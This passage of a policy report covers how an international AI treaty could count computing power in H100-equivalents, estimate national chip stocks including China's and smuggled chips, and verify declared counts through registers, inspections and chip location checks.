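Amazon's chips have gone through a similar change. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) write in *AWS Challenger* that software used to be a huge obstacle for Trainium but no longer is. By November 2026, Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's TPUs were matching or beating the GB300 on cost per token in InferenceX, a public benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis. These results show that a chipmaker can overcome a reputation for poor software, and an agreement that permanently counted each Trainium chip as fewer H100-equivalents because of its software would now be out of date. They don't show that one Trainium3 equals one GB300, because cost per token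 depends on a chip's price as well as its speed.

McGuire cites a finding by researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. The chip counts as 0.76 H100e, so a fleet of 910Cs counted as one million H100e would do the work of roughly 790,000 H100s. The shortfall may be greater in large clusters, since IFP describes Huawei's software as prone to malfunction and hard to fix, especially at scale.

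Some Chinese chips do less work than they could because they aren't fully used. Liang reported in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (July 2026) that China was short of advanced computing capacity while part of its lower- and mid-tier capacity sat underused. Liang blames the underuse on incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between owners and customers.

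A treaty need not discount a party's chips for bad software. If it did, the party could gain extra compute outside the cap by fixing its software. Meta's engineers improved their results without replacing a chip, and AI agents are making such work easier. A ratio based on hardware avoids this problem, though it is unfair for a while to the party with worse software.

### Limits on both speed and memory

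The most direct fix is to set two limits and require each party to stay under both. The US thresholds do this for single chips, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does it for small clusters, with memory size as one of the limits. A national version could cap both total speed and total memory bandwidth at the level of a million H100s. A party could then own about 840,000 H20s, compared with 6.7 million under a limit on speed alone.

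Counting each chip by whichever of its two ratings is higher gives a single total that works for a cap but fails when a party has to give up chips. Suppose an agreement required a country to destroy 500,000 H100e. The country could comply by destroying 420,000 H20s, whose higher rating is for memory bandwidth, and lose only 63,000 H100e of arithmetic speed. If the agreement used two separate totals, both would have to fall by the required amount.

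Chinese companies bought most of their H20s legally and would want to count them by speed, while the United States would want to include memory. Including memory would also make Huawei's 910C take up more of China's allowance. According to IFP, the B30A has at least 25% more memory bandwidth than the 910C, which means the 910C has at most about 96% of an H100's memory bandwidth, compared with 76% of its speed. The change would affect Nvidia's largest chips less, because a GB300 has about 2.4 times an H100's memory bandwidth and 2.5 times its speed.

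The parties would also have to agree on what counts as memory. The usual measure covers high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor. Shafiq and Biewer point out that the LPU, a chip from the company Groq, has none. It stores data on the processor and moves 150,000 gigabytes per second, 45 times as much as an H100. A rule that covered only high-bandwidth memory would count the LPU as zero, while a rule that included memory on the processor would count it as 45 H100s. Neither figure is reasonable, because each LPU holds so little data that an operator needs a great many of them to run a large model. The problem now has practical importance, since Nvidia paid $20 billion to license the technology.

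Two limits would still leave out the links between chips. Scher and colleagues use link speed to decide which chips form a cluster, but a full count would also need to include the size of the group each chip works in.

### Separate ratios for training and inference

Another approach gives every chip two ratios. A GB300 might count as 2.5 H100e for training and 25 for agentic inference, while an H20 might count as 0.15 and 1.2. This would bring the count much closer to the work each fleet can do.

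H100-equivalents for training and H100-equivalents for inference cannot be added together. Suppose a company has 40,000 GB300s and uses half for training and half to serve customers. With a single ratio for both uses, training takes up 50% of its compute. With separate ratios, the company has 50,000 H100e in training and 500,000 in inference, so training appears to take up only 9%. That would put it far below a 20% cap on training, even though it uses its chips the same way. Separate ratios therefore need separate limits, or a share calculated within each kind of work.

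Counting training and inference separately also makes job classification more important. In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts at a task, which is inference, and then learns from their scores, which is training. The chips that generate the attempts could count as 2.5 or 25 H100e each, depending on how the rules classify that work. A company close to its training limit would call it inference, and vice versa. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing to calculate the total, and not needing to know this is the main advantage of the H100e.

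American companies have many more GB300s than Chinese companies do, so the United States would argue for a low inference ratio for that chip and China for a high one. They would swap positions on the H20. A treaty aimed at large training runs can avoid this dispute by using only the training ratio. For a treaty meant to limit automated research, leaving out inference would miss much of the relevant computing capacity.

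### Ratios from measured performance

Inspectors could run the same models on each chip and compare the results instead of relying on data sheets. This would settle whether a GB300 should count the same as a GB200, as it does by 8-bit speed, or 1.5 times as much, as it does by TPP. On one recent model, with each user receiving 135 tokens per second, SemiAnalysis measured 14,234 tokens per second per chip for the GB200 and 16,586 for the GB300. By that test, a GB300 does 1.17 times the work of a GB200, which is between the two data-sheet ratios.

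But a change in the test conditions can alter the results enormously. Nexithon Technologies cites two results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, from tests by the industry group MLCommons:

| Requests at once | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second for each user | Time within which 90% of requests got a first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 161 | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | 9.2 seconds |

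The total differs by a factor of 61. One way to choose between such results is to count only requests the system completes within set time limits, a measure called goodput. The parties would then have to agree on the limits. A person waiting for an answer may care about a one-second delay, but a company running research agents overnight may not, so limits designed for chatbots could greatly understate a chip's value for R&D.

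The equipment around a chip also affects how much work it does. The companies WEKA and Nebius tested a server with eight B300s on recorded coding sessions. When they added shared storage for the caches, they got 3.7 times as many tokens from each hour of chip use. Without the storage, 60% of the prompt-reading work went on text the system had already processed in the session. If an owner added the storage after an inspector had tested the server, the inspector's ratio would be nearly four times too low.

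SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* argues that fixed benchmarks also go out of date quickly and that participants submit software built specially for them, so SemiAnalysis keeps rerunning its own. But developers don't always test new models on old chips. For GLM 5.3, a recent 744-billion-weight model, SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 GB300 vs H200* gives 15,727 tokens per second per chip on the GB300 and no result for the H200. Inspectors could compare new chips with the H100 through a chain of older tests, but each test would add error.

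Chip makers now tune their software to get high test scores and attract customers. Under an agreement that caps compute, chip owners would instead want low scores so that they could have more chips, and they could easily lower their scores by running the test with poor software. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* advises users to treat a disappointing result as a sign that the software needs more work. An inspector might not be able to tell whether the software was unfinished or deliberately poor.

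As a safeguard, each side could tune the software for the other's chips, with the best result anyone achieved going on record. American engineers would have an incentive to get a high score from a Huawei chip, and Chinese engineers from a GB300. The parties would have to exchange hardware and technical documents that their export controls may now forbid them to share. Measured results are probably more useful for finding chips whose paper rating is badly wrong than for setting every ratio.

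### Electricity as a check

Power draw offers a check that doesn't depend on a chip maker's claims. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, for example, starts its estimate for OpenAI from the power capacity the company disclosed for its data centres. If a site declared 100,000 H100e but drew enough electricity for a million, its operator would need to explain the difference.

The check is coarse because the power needed per H100e varies so much. Epoch AI gives about 700,000 H100e and 1.1 gigawatts for one very large data centre, or roughly 1,570 watts per H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports over 10 gigawatts for over 15 million H100e worldwide in January 2026, or about 670 watts each. Part of the difference may come from cooling and other equipment, which a site's capacity has to cover. At these two rates,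 OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would support 1.2 million or 2.8 million H100e.

Knowing the type of chip would narrow the range, but an inspector could still misjudge a new design. OpenAI claims that the 700-watt chip it developed with Broadcom produces up to 1.9 times as many tokens per kilowatt as a 1,400-watt Nvidia chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU*. An inspector who assumed Nvidia's efficiency could underestimate the output of a data centre full of OpenAI's chips by nearly half.

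Limiting electricity instead of chips would avoid the need for conversion ratios, but it would favour the party with more efficient chips. IFP estimates that Nvidia's best Blackwell servers have 2.5 times as much processing performance per watt as Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which links 384 of its 910C chips. If the United States used those Nvidia servers and China used CloudMatrix, a limit of 10 gigawatts each would leave the United States with about 2.5 times as much computing power. China would also give up the advantage of generating far more electricity than the United States.

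### A shared table of ratios

Someone has to turn these differences into a number for each chip. Dean and Larsen's proposal for compute disclosures has an appendix on aggregating data from mixed chips, and their shorter summary weights each job by its "quality-adjusted GPU-hours". "Quality" could include memory and links as well as speed. That is sensible for an audit of one company's accounts, but between two governments it would leave too much room for each to choose the qualities that suited it.

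A joint technical body could publish a table of ratios so that every owner of a given chip would use the same one. This would also keep disputes over ratios separate from inspections of particular sites. The body could start from specified speeds and memory bandwidths, which are easy to collect, and order tests when one side presented evidence that a rating was badly wrong.

The body that rates new chips would have to work quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. That was about 65% more chips than in the quarter before, but their combined computing power had doubled because the newer chips were faster. It reached 2 million H100e, more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. If the body took three months to rate a new chip, a party could install a large amount of computing power before anyone knew how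 to count it.

Until the body had rated a new chip, the chip could count by default for as much as the fastest one in the table, which by TPP would now be Nvidia's Rubin at 8.85 H100e. Owners would then have a reason to submit their chips for testing early. The default would also need a ceiling on memory or on chips per site, in case a new design was faster than anything in the table.

Revising an existing ratio is harder. Suppose a country's limit is one million H100e, and it has exactly that much of one chip. If a new test raises the chip's ratio by 17%, the country is 170,000 H100e over the limit without having bought anything. It would fight the revision, and its rival would have a reason to keep asking for new tests. The body could apply the new ratio only to chips installed later, but then identical chips installed at different times would count differently, and inspectors would have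 to track when each one was installed.

It seems better to leave a chip's ratio alone once the body has set it, except to correct an error or a false specification. If software improvements let existing chips do more work, the overall cap could be lowered instead, at a fixed date and with time for owners to adjust. The parties would argue about the size of the reduction, but it would affect both of them, whereas a change to one chip's ratio may affect only one party.

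The choice of the H100 as the unit will matter less than these rules. By January 2026, the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder. Working H100s will eventually be scarce. That won't affect a definition based on fixed numbers, but ratios based on tests require working H100s, so the body might keep a few H100 servers in storage.

Shafiq and Biewer would go further and give up the search for one measure that suits every design. They propose modeling each family of chips separately, based on what limits that family in practice. They want to forecast progress in computing, where an analyst can accept several answers, but a cap needs a definite figure to compare with a party's total. The table could still have separate columns for speed, memory bandwidth, memory size and the number of chips in a linked group. Negotiators could then limit more than one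 of these and add a column when a design like the LPU doesn't fit.

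## How well can outsiders estimate a country's chips?

Once the parties have agreed how many H100-equivalents (H100e) each chip counts for, inspectors would still have to count the chips, with the owner's consent. Researchers already estimate the numbers without that consent, mainly from company accounts, satellite images and court records. They know the world total fairly well but are much less sure how much of it each country has.

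### What chip makers sell

A few companies design most of the world's AI chips, and Epoch AI's estimate of world capacity starts from their accounts. As You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, explain, the basic step is to divide a company's revenue from AI chips by the average price of a chip. In the second quarter of 2024, for example, AMD said its MI300 chips had brought in more than $1 billion. Press and analyst reports put the price of the main model at $10,000 to $15,000. Taking the middle of that range:

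- $1 billion ÷ $12,500 = 80,000 chips
- 80,000 chips × 1.32 = about 106,000 H100e

Epoch AI estimates 107,000 H100e for that chip and quarter, with a 90% interval from 84,000 to 136,000. It gets the interval by repeating the calculation many times with prices, revenues and product mixes drawn at random from plausible ranges.

The Nvidia estimates are the firmest, because the company has disclosed some of its total shipments. Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys, so You and colleagues estimate the number from the revenue of its supplier, Broadcom, and from what each chip probably costs to make. Their Amazon estimates are the weakest. They think two data-centre campuses held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026, and assume this was about half of all the Trainium2s in use. They put 1 million of the chips at the Indiana campus, but another Epoch estimate for that campus is only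 about 700,000 at nearly the same date. Using the lower figure would cut their estimate of the total from about 2.5 million chips to 2 million.

For most of Epoch's intervals for a given chip and quarter, the top is roughly twice the bottom. The world total should be more certain, since an overestimate for one company may cancel an underestimate for another.

The total also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch reported that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. At that rate, the true stock would be 27% above an estimate made three months earlier.

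Epoch's count doesn't subtract worn-out chips, and it includes chips that buyers have received but not yet switched on. It covers only five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. ChinaTalk counts nine smaller Chinese makers whose chips total about 204,000 H100e. That is 1% of the 20 million H100e world total that ChinaTalk quotes from Epoch, but nearly a quarter of the computing power China has made for itself.

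Sales figures show who made a chip and often who bought it, but not where it ended up. Epoch uses customs records to estimate this, and they suggest that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Smuggling distorts the national shares but not the world total, because the maker's reported revenue already includes the smuggled chips.

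### What satellites and permits show

Epoch AI also looks for large AI data centres in news reports, company announcements and satellite images. It distinguishes them from warehouses and factories by their combination of cooling equipment on or around the building, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Its analysts then look for local permits. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application may list each generator's capacity and include blueprints.

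Analysts can estimate a building's power from its cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each. Epoch's model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The flow of cooling water stated in a permit works out to almost exactly the same figure.

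Epoch estimates the number of chips in a building by dividing the building's power by the power each installed chip needs. Outsiders can rarely see which type of chip is installed, so Epoch's analysts usually infer it from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

Specifications suggest that the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, but its errors have been smaller in practice. Where Epoch had another estimate for comparison, the model's result was 77% to 118% of that estimate. Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a building far too small to use that much power.

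On 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the missing capacity is probably not hidden. The database concentrates on large sites, mainly in the United States, that opened in 2024 or later. Data centres below 100 megawatts attract less attention, but there are many of them. The capacity of some large buildings is also hard to estimate from outside. Amazon's standard design has no obvious external fans, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

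The two methods are not fully independent. The 46% coverage figure is a share of the total estimated from chip sales, so an error in that total changes the coverage. The site count often uses sales data to identify the type of chip at a site, and the estimate of Amazon's sales is based on its sites. Agreement between the two counts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between fully independent counts.

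Chinese sites are harder to study. Substations there are often inside buildings, and public permits vary by country. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used an Epoch dataset to compare countries but treated its Chinese figures as lower bounds, because coverage was limited and information on Chinese computing is scarce. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, report that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. They count over 24 gigawatts across more than 1,000 facilities. That figure can't be converted directly into a number of AI chips, because data centres also serve websites, banks and phone networks.

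### Huawei's Horinger site

The best-studied Chinese example is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the campus had 81,000 H100e in operation, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern zone because it has few cooling towers, which makes it unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. The other two zones have four finished buildings with enough cooling for about 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three of them appeared to be running. Signs included coloured "ghosts" around the cooling fans in satellite images, which occur when the blades are moving, and water vapour above a cooling tower.

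Epoch then reduced the capacity to allow for empty racks, using a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the surrounding district. This gave 170 megawatts for the three running buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Cottier and Bye inferred from Huawei's sales over time that the buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

The estimate depends heavily on the inference that Huawei fills its own data centre with its own chips. There are good reasons to think so, but the images don't prove it. At Epoch's figure of 2,090 watts for an installed Nvidia GB200, 170 megawatts could run about 81,000 of those chips, or 206,000 H100e, which is well above the top of the published interval. The buildings might look much the same from above with either kind of chip inside.

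SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity. Horinger roughly matches the capacity of the largest site in August 2024, a Google data centre that Epoch AI puts at 80,000 H100e. Cottier and Bye searched widely for Chinese AI data centres and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The comparison shows how far China is behind in building large sites, which matters because they make it easier to train the biggest models. It is a poor guide to China's total computing capacity, since Horinger holds only a small fraction of the country's chips.

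### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through the end of 2025, about a third of the AI compute in the country. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled.

A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China, so the analysts estimated the quantity of smuggled chips twice, once from evidence of each step.

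The first estimate uses indictments and news reports about chips diverted from legal channels. The alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100e, and two of them account for almost nine-tenths of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's records of Megaspeed's sites showed only about 86,000, leaving 50,000 unexplained. The model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

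The analysts reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment matters far more. Suppose 150,000 H100e of the alleged diversions really reached China. If investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the model's median, the true total is 600,000. It is about 190,000 if they detect 80%, and 1.5 million if they detect 10%. Nobody knows the detection rate, so the analysts based their guess partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators who catch an offender can often uncover earlier offences. The full diversion model gives a median of 530,000 H100e, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

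The second estimate uses evidence of resale inside China, where selling these chips is legal and sellers advertise. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. This method comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Both inputs are very uncertain, so the model allows for 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds chips that end users smuggled in without a dealer. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

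Epoch took a weighted average of random draws from the two models, giving more weight to the diversion model because it is based on specific cases. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure, because both models include a small chance of very large totals and averaging the draws raises the median. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the two models' errors are mostly unrelated. Some of the same shipments and news reports appear in both models, so the true uncertainty may be somewhat wider than the published range.

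### China's total

ChinaTalk estimated the computing power available to China by adding up four sources, mostly for chips delivered by the end of 2025.

| Source | Median, H100e | 90% range | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | How many A100s went to China before the first US controls |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Smuggling that nobody detected |
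| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Conversion ratios, especially for Huawei's chips |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Which foreign data centres serve Chinese customers |
| All sources | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

A colleague working separately estimated the total from the computing needed to train and run China's AI models, and also got about 2.8 million. This agreement makes it less likely that the figure is off by a factor of several, but the ranges are so wide that the match may be partly luck. ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is right to within a factor of ten.

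The rented chips are the largest item, and they are outside China. Without them, the total is about 1.8 million H100e, or 2 million with Epoch's larger smuggling estimate. Which total to use depends on whether one is estimating the chips on China's territory or the chips its companies can use. The difference is likely to grow. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports a forecast that Chinese companies' remote access will rise from about 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

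### The official Chinese figure

China's government publishes its own total in exaFLOP/s (billions of billions of operations per second). According to the latest figure from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the country had 2,592 exaFLOP/s of "intelligent" computing capacity at the end of September 2026, 146% more than a year earlier (周 and 赵, 2026, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua).

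The ministry described these as floating-point operations but didn't give their precision. The figure therefore has two obvious readings:

- 16-bit: 2,592 exaFLOP/s ÷ 989 trillion FLOP/s = 2.62 million H100e
- 8-bit: 2,592 exaFLOP/s ÷ 1,979 trillion FLOP/s = 1.31 million H100e

The next table applies both readings to other official figures. The 2025 total comes from the National Data Administration, as reported in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The June figure comes from Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026), and the 2030 target from TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026).

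| Date | Official figure, exaFLOP/s | H100e if 16-bit | H100e if 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million | 0.80 million |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million | 1.10 million |
| End of September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 million | 1.31 million |
| Target for 2030 | 9,800 | 9.91 million | 4.95 million |

The 16-bit reading is probably right. ChinaTalk's three sources inside the country add up to 1.82 million H100e, or 1.36 million without smuggled chips. The 16-bit reading for the end of 2025, 1.61 million, falls between them. On the 8-bit reading, officials would have missed more than half of the chips that ChinaTalk counted, or more than 40% of the non-smuggled chips if they counted no smuggled ones. The wording also suggests 16 bits, since the 8-bit rating of Huawei's 910B is for whole-number operations, not floating-point ones. Neither argument is conclusive, because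 ChinaTalk's estimate could be too high and officials may not count every private cluster.

The official series may also mix definitions. Growth of 146% in the year to September 2026 implies a total of about 1,054 exaFLOP/s in September 2025. Three months later, the National Data Administration's figure was 1,590, which is 51% higher. Over the next nine months, the total rose by only 63%. China may have installed an unusual number of chips in late 2025, or the two agencies may count different things.

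Officials seem able to make a good count. In September 2026 the ministry announced that it had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power across the country, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). If so, outsiders could learn a good deal just from a note on which chips the total includes and at what precision.

The Top500 ranks the world's supercomputers by their measured speed on a test that uses 64-bit numbers, whereas the Chinese total of 2,592 exaFLOP/s appears to add up the rated speeds of AI chips at much lower precision. Comparing the two directly makes the Chinese total look absurdly large. El Capitan, the American machine that ranked first in November 2024, scored about 1.7 exaFLOP/s, so China's total would equal about 1,500 such machines. But El Capitan contains about 44,500 AMD chips, according to You and colleagues, and each counts as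 roughly one H100e. Its peak 16-bit speed is therefore about 44 exaFLOP/s, 25 times its Top500 score. If the Chinese figure is also for 16-bit operations, it equals about 60 El Capitans. The Top500 is also a poor guide to national totals, because owners choose whether to enter and most commercial AI data centres aren't on the list.

### Counting errors and conversion errors

An estimate in H100e can be wrong because it uses the wrong number of chips, the wrong mix of models, or the wrong conversion ratio for a model. Estimates of smuggled chips differ for the first two reasons. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 was 216,000 chips, or 312,000 H100e, and Epoch AI later estimated 280,000 chips, or 480,000 H100e. Both used the same 8-bit conversion ratios, but Epoch estimated 30% more chips and assumed that a larger share were new Blackwell models, which raised its average H100e per chip by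 19%. Its total was therefore 54% higher.

The same chip count can convert to different H100e totals, depending on the assumed mix of models. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought roughly 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk assumed nearly all of them were H100s and H200s and counted 140,000 H100e. Epoch assumed about a third were older A100s and converted the CNAS estimate to 103,000 H100e. Undetected smuggling is a much larger source of uncertainty and could alone change the total severalfold.

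The mix of models matters just as much for Huawei. For 2025, You and colleagues cite a SemiAnalysis projection of 805,000 Ascend chips and an estimate of 700,000 from the research firm Bernstein. The counts differ by only 15%. But SemiAnalysis expected most of the chips to be 910Cs, while Bernstein expected equal numbers of 910Cs and 910Bs, which are less than half as fast. At ChinaTalk's ratios, the SemiAnalysis projection comes to about 550,000 H100e and Bernstein's to about 390,000, a difference of 43%. The US Commerce Department's figure was only 200,000, possibly because it covered only chips made entirely in China.

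The conversion ratios add more error. Published 16-bit speeds for versions of the 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, so a fleet of these chips could count for 43% more at the top of the range than at the bottom. The 910C's range is much narrower, from 780 to 800. An error in a ratio affects every chip of that model in the same direction, so counting more of them doesn't average it out. But it is easier to correct than an error in the chip count. A reliable specification or a test of a few chips would fix the ratio for the whole fleet, while someone who finds a missing chip in one warehouse learns little about how many are in the others.

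## How would inspectors check a declared count?

Suppose a country declares a data centre with 560 racks of Nvidia's GB200 systems. At 72 chips per rack and 2.53 H100-equivalents (H100e) per chip, that is 40,320 chips, or about 102,000 H100e. Outside researchers have to estimate chip numbers from indirect evidence, but treaty inspectors could read the owner's records, walk through the building and attach instruments to the machines.

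| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory and sales records | That a chip exists, its model and its first buyer | Where the chip is now | Usable now, but easy to forge |
| Register of serial numbers | Which chips each owner declares, and where | Chips that nobody declared | Less than a year to set up |
| Visits | That the declared chips are present and working | What the chips do between visits | Usable now |
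| Location reports from chips | Roughly where a chip is | The exact building, and who is using the chip | In use on some Nvidia chips, but probably not secure against a state |
| Continuous monitoring | What the chips are doing | Chips outside the monitored site | Cameras and power meters now; most other methods need research |

### From the factory to the register

Inspectors would first compare the declared count with the number of chips that factories produced. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 factories that make cutting-edge AI chips. Three companies supply high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML supplies the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. If factories shipped a million chips in a year and owners registered 980,000, inspectors would know that 20,000 were missing, but not who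 had them.

Paperwork becomes less reliable after the first sale. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers and a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers. An auditor could follow a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse logs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates this check as low in effectiveness, because companies can forge documents and hide their owners. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with the company's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

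A register would list each chip's serial number, model, owner and site, and owners would update it whenever a chip moved or changed hands. Inspectors could then calculate the total in H100e by applying the agreed ratio to each model. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a register in less than a year. Existing US records could not replace it, because export filings show how many chips a customer has received over time, not how many it has now, and only some approved foreign data centres have to keep inventory logs and report on them twice a year.

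The register's main weakness is undeclared chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that they focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones. New chips are easier to track because inspectors can start at the factory. For chips already sold, the paper cites Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. (These are probably H100-equivalents, since the total matches Epoch's figure in that unit.) Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are counted in China's total, and the rest belong to smaller or unknown owners. Even a known owner may not have disclosed where its chips are.

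### Visiting the site

At the data centre, inspectors would compare serial numbers on the machines with the register, but they wouldn't need to read all 40,320. If 1% of the declared chips were missing or fake, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only 0.1% were missing or fake, the chance would fall to 26%. The chances would be almost the same at a data centre ten times larger.

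Inspectors can sample entries from the register and look for those chips on site, which reveals any that are missing, perhaps because they were moved to a secret site. This won't find chips that the owner left off the register, so inspectors also have to pick machines on the floor and check that they are listed.

A serial number on a label doesn't prove that a working chip is behind it. In the Supermicro smuggling case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up dummy servers, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, to replace machines they had already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone who shows them around, look for altered labels and test whether the equipment works. A short speed test would also help confirm the chip model. This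 matters for a total in H100e because a swapped chip might count for much less than the declared one.

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective, but they are expensive and intrusive. Video tours are cheaper and get a medium rating, partly because an owner could stage the scene or generate false footage with AI. A newer idea is to ask an owner, at short notice, to send back specific chips chosen at random. An owner who had secretly sold them would struggle to comply.

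Between visits, cameras and guards could watch for chips leaving the building. Scher and Thiergart cite nuclear weapons treaties as a precedent for this shared monitoring. The methods are technically simple, and MIRI's *Summary* of their work says inspections could begin almost immediately. The difficulty is political, because each government would have to let foreign inspectors into some of its most valuable facilities.

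### Location reports from the chips

A server at a known location can help to verify where a chip is by sending it a signal and measuring how long the reply takes. The chip signs its reply with a secret digital key stored in its hardware. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 200 kilometres away. An operator can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light. The method can therefore show that a chip is no farther away than its owner says, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. Developers have demonstrated it on H100s. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide.

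Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), but gave no start date. The tool combines server data with communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 chips. That is probably less than 2% of Nvidia's chips, since Huang's earlier figures imply that the company had shipped about 7 million chips of its two main recent generations by late 2025.

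Estimates of the method's accuracy vary:

- About 20 miles at best, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, whose figure reaches the public third-hand in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).
- About 50 miles, according to the CAIS Action Fund, which supports a US bill to require location checks on advanced chips.
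- A median of about 60 miles, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the same bill.

Any of these is enough to tell most countries apart, but none would reliably distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one across the strait in Malaysia, or a declared building from an undeclared one a few miles away. The method also can't show who is renting a chip, and it provides little information about chips in transit or in storage.

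Avellar and Grunewald rate location checks based on delay as highly effective, while Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough. They disagree largely because they assume different opponents. Avellar and Grunewald want to make smuggling more expensive, whereas Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on cheating. If a state extracted a chip's secret key, another device could answer in the chip's place.

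In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that new chips with better security would take at least two years. A separate secure processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case with an existing chip, might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel suggest identifying each chip by quirks in its hardware instead of by a key. Their prototype recognised individual GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. In the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang conceded that no company could stop smuggling alone.

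### Why a correct count is not enough

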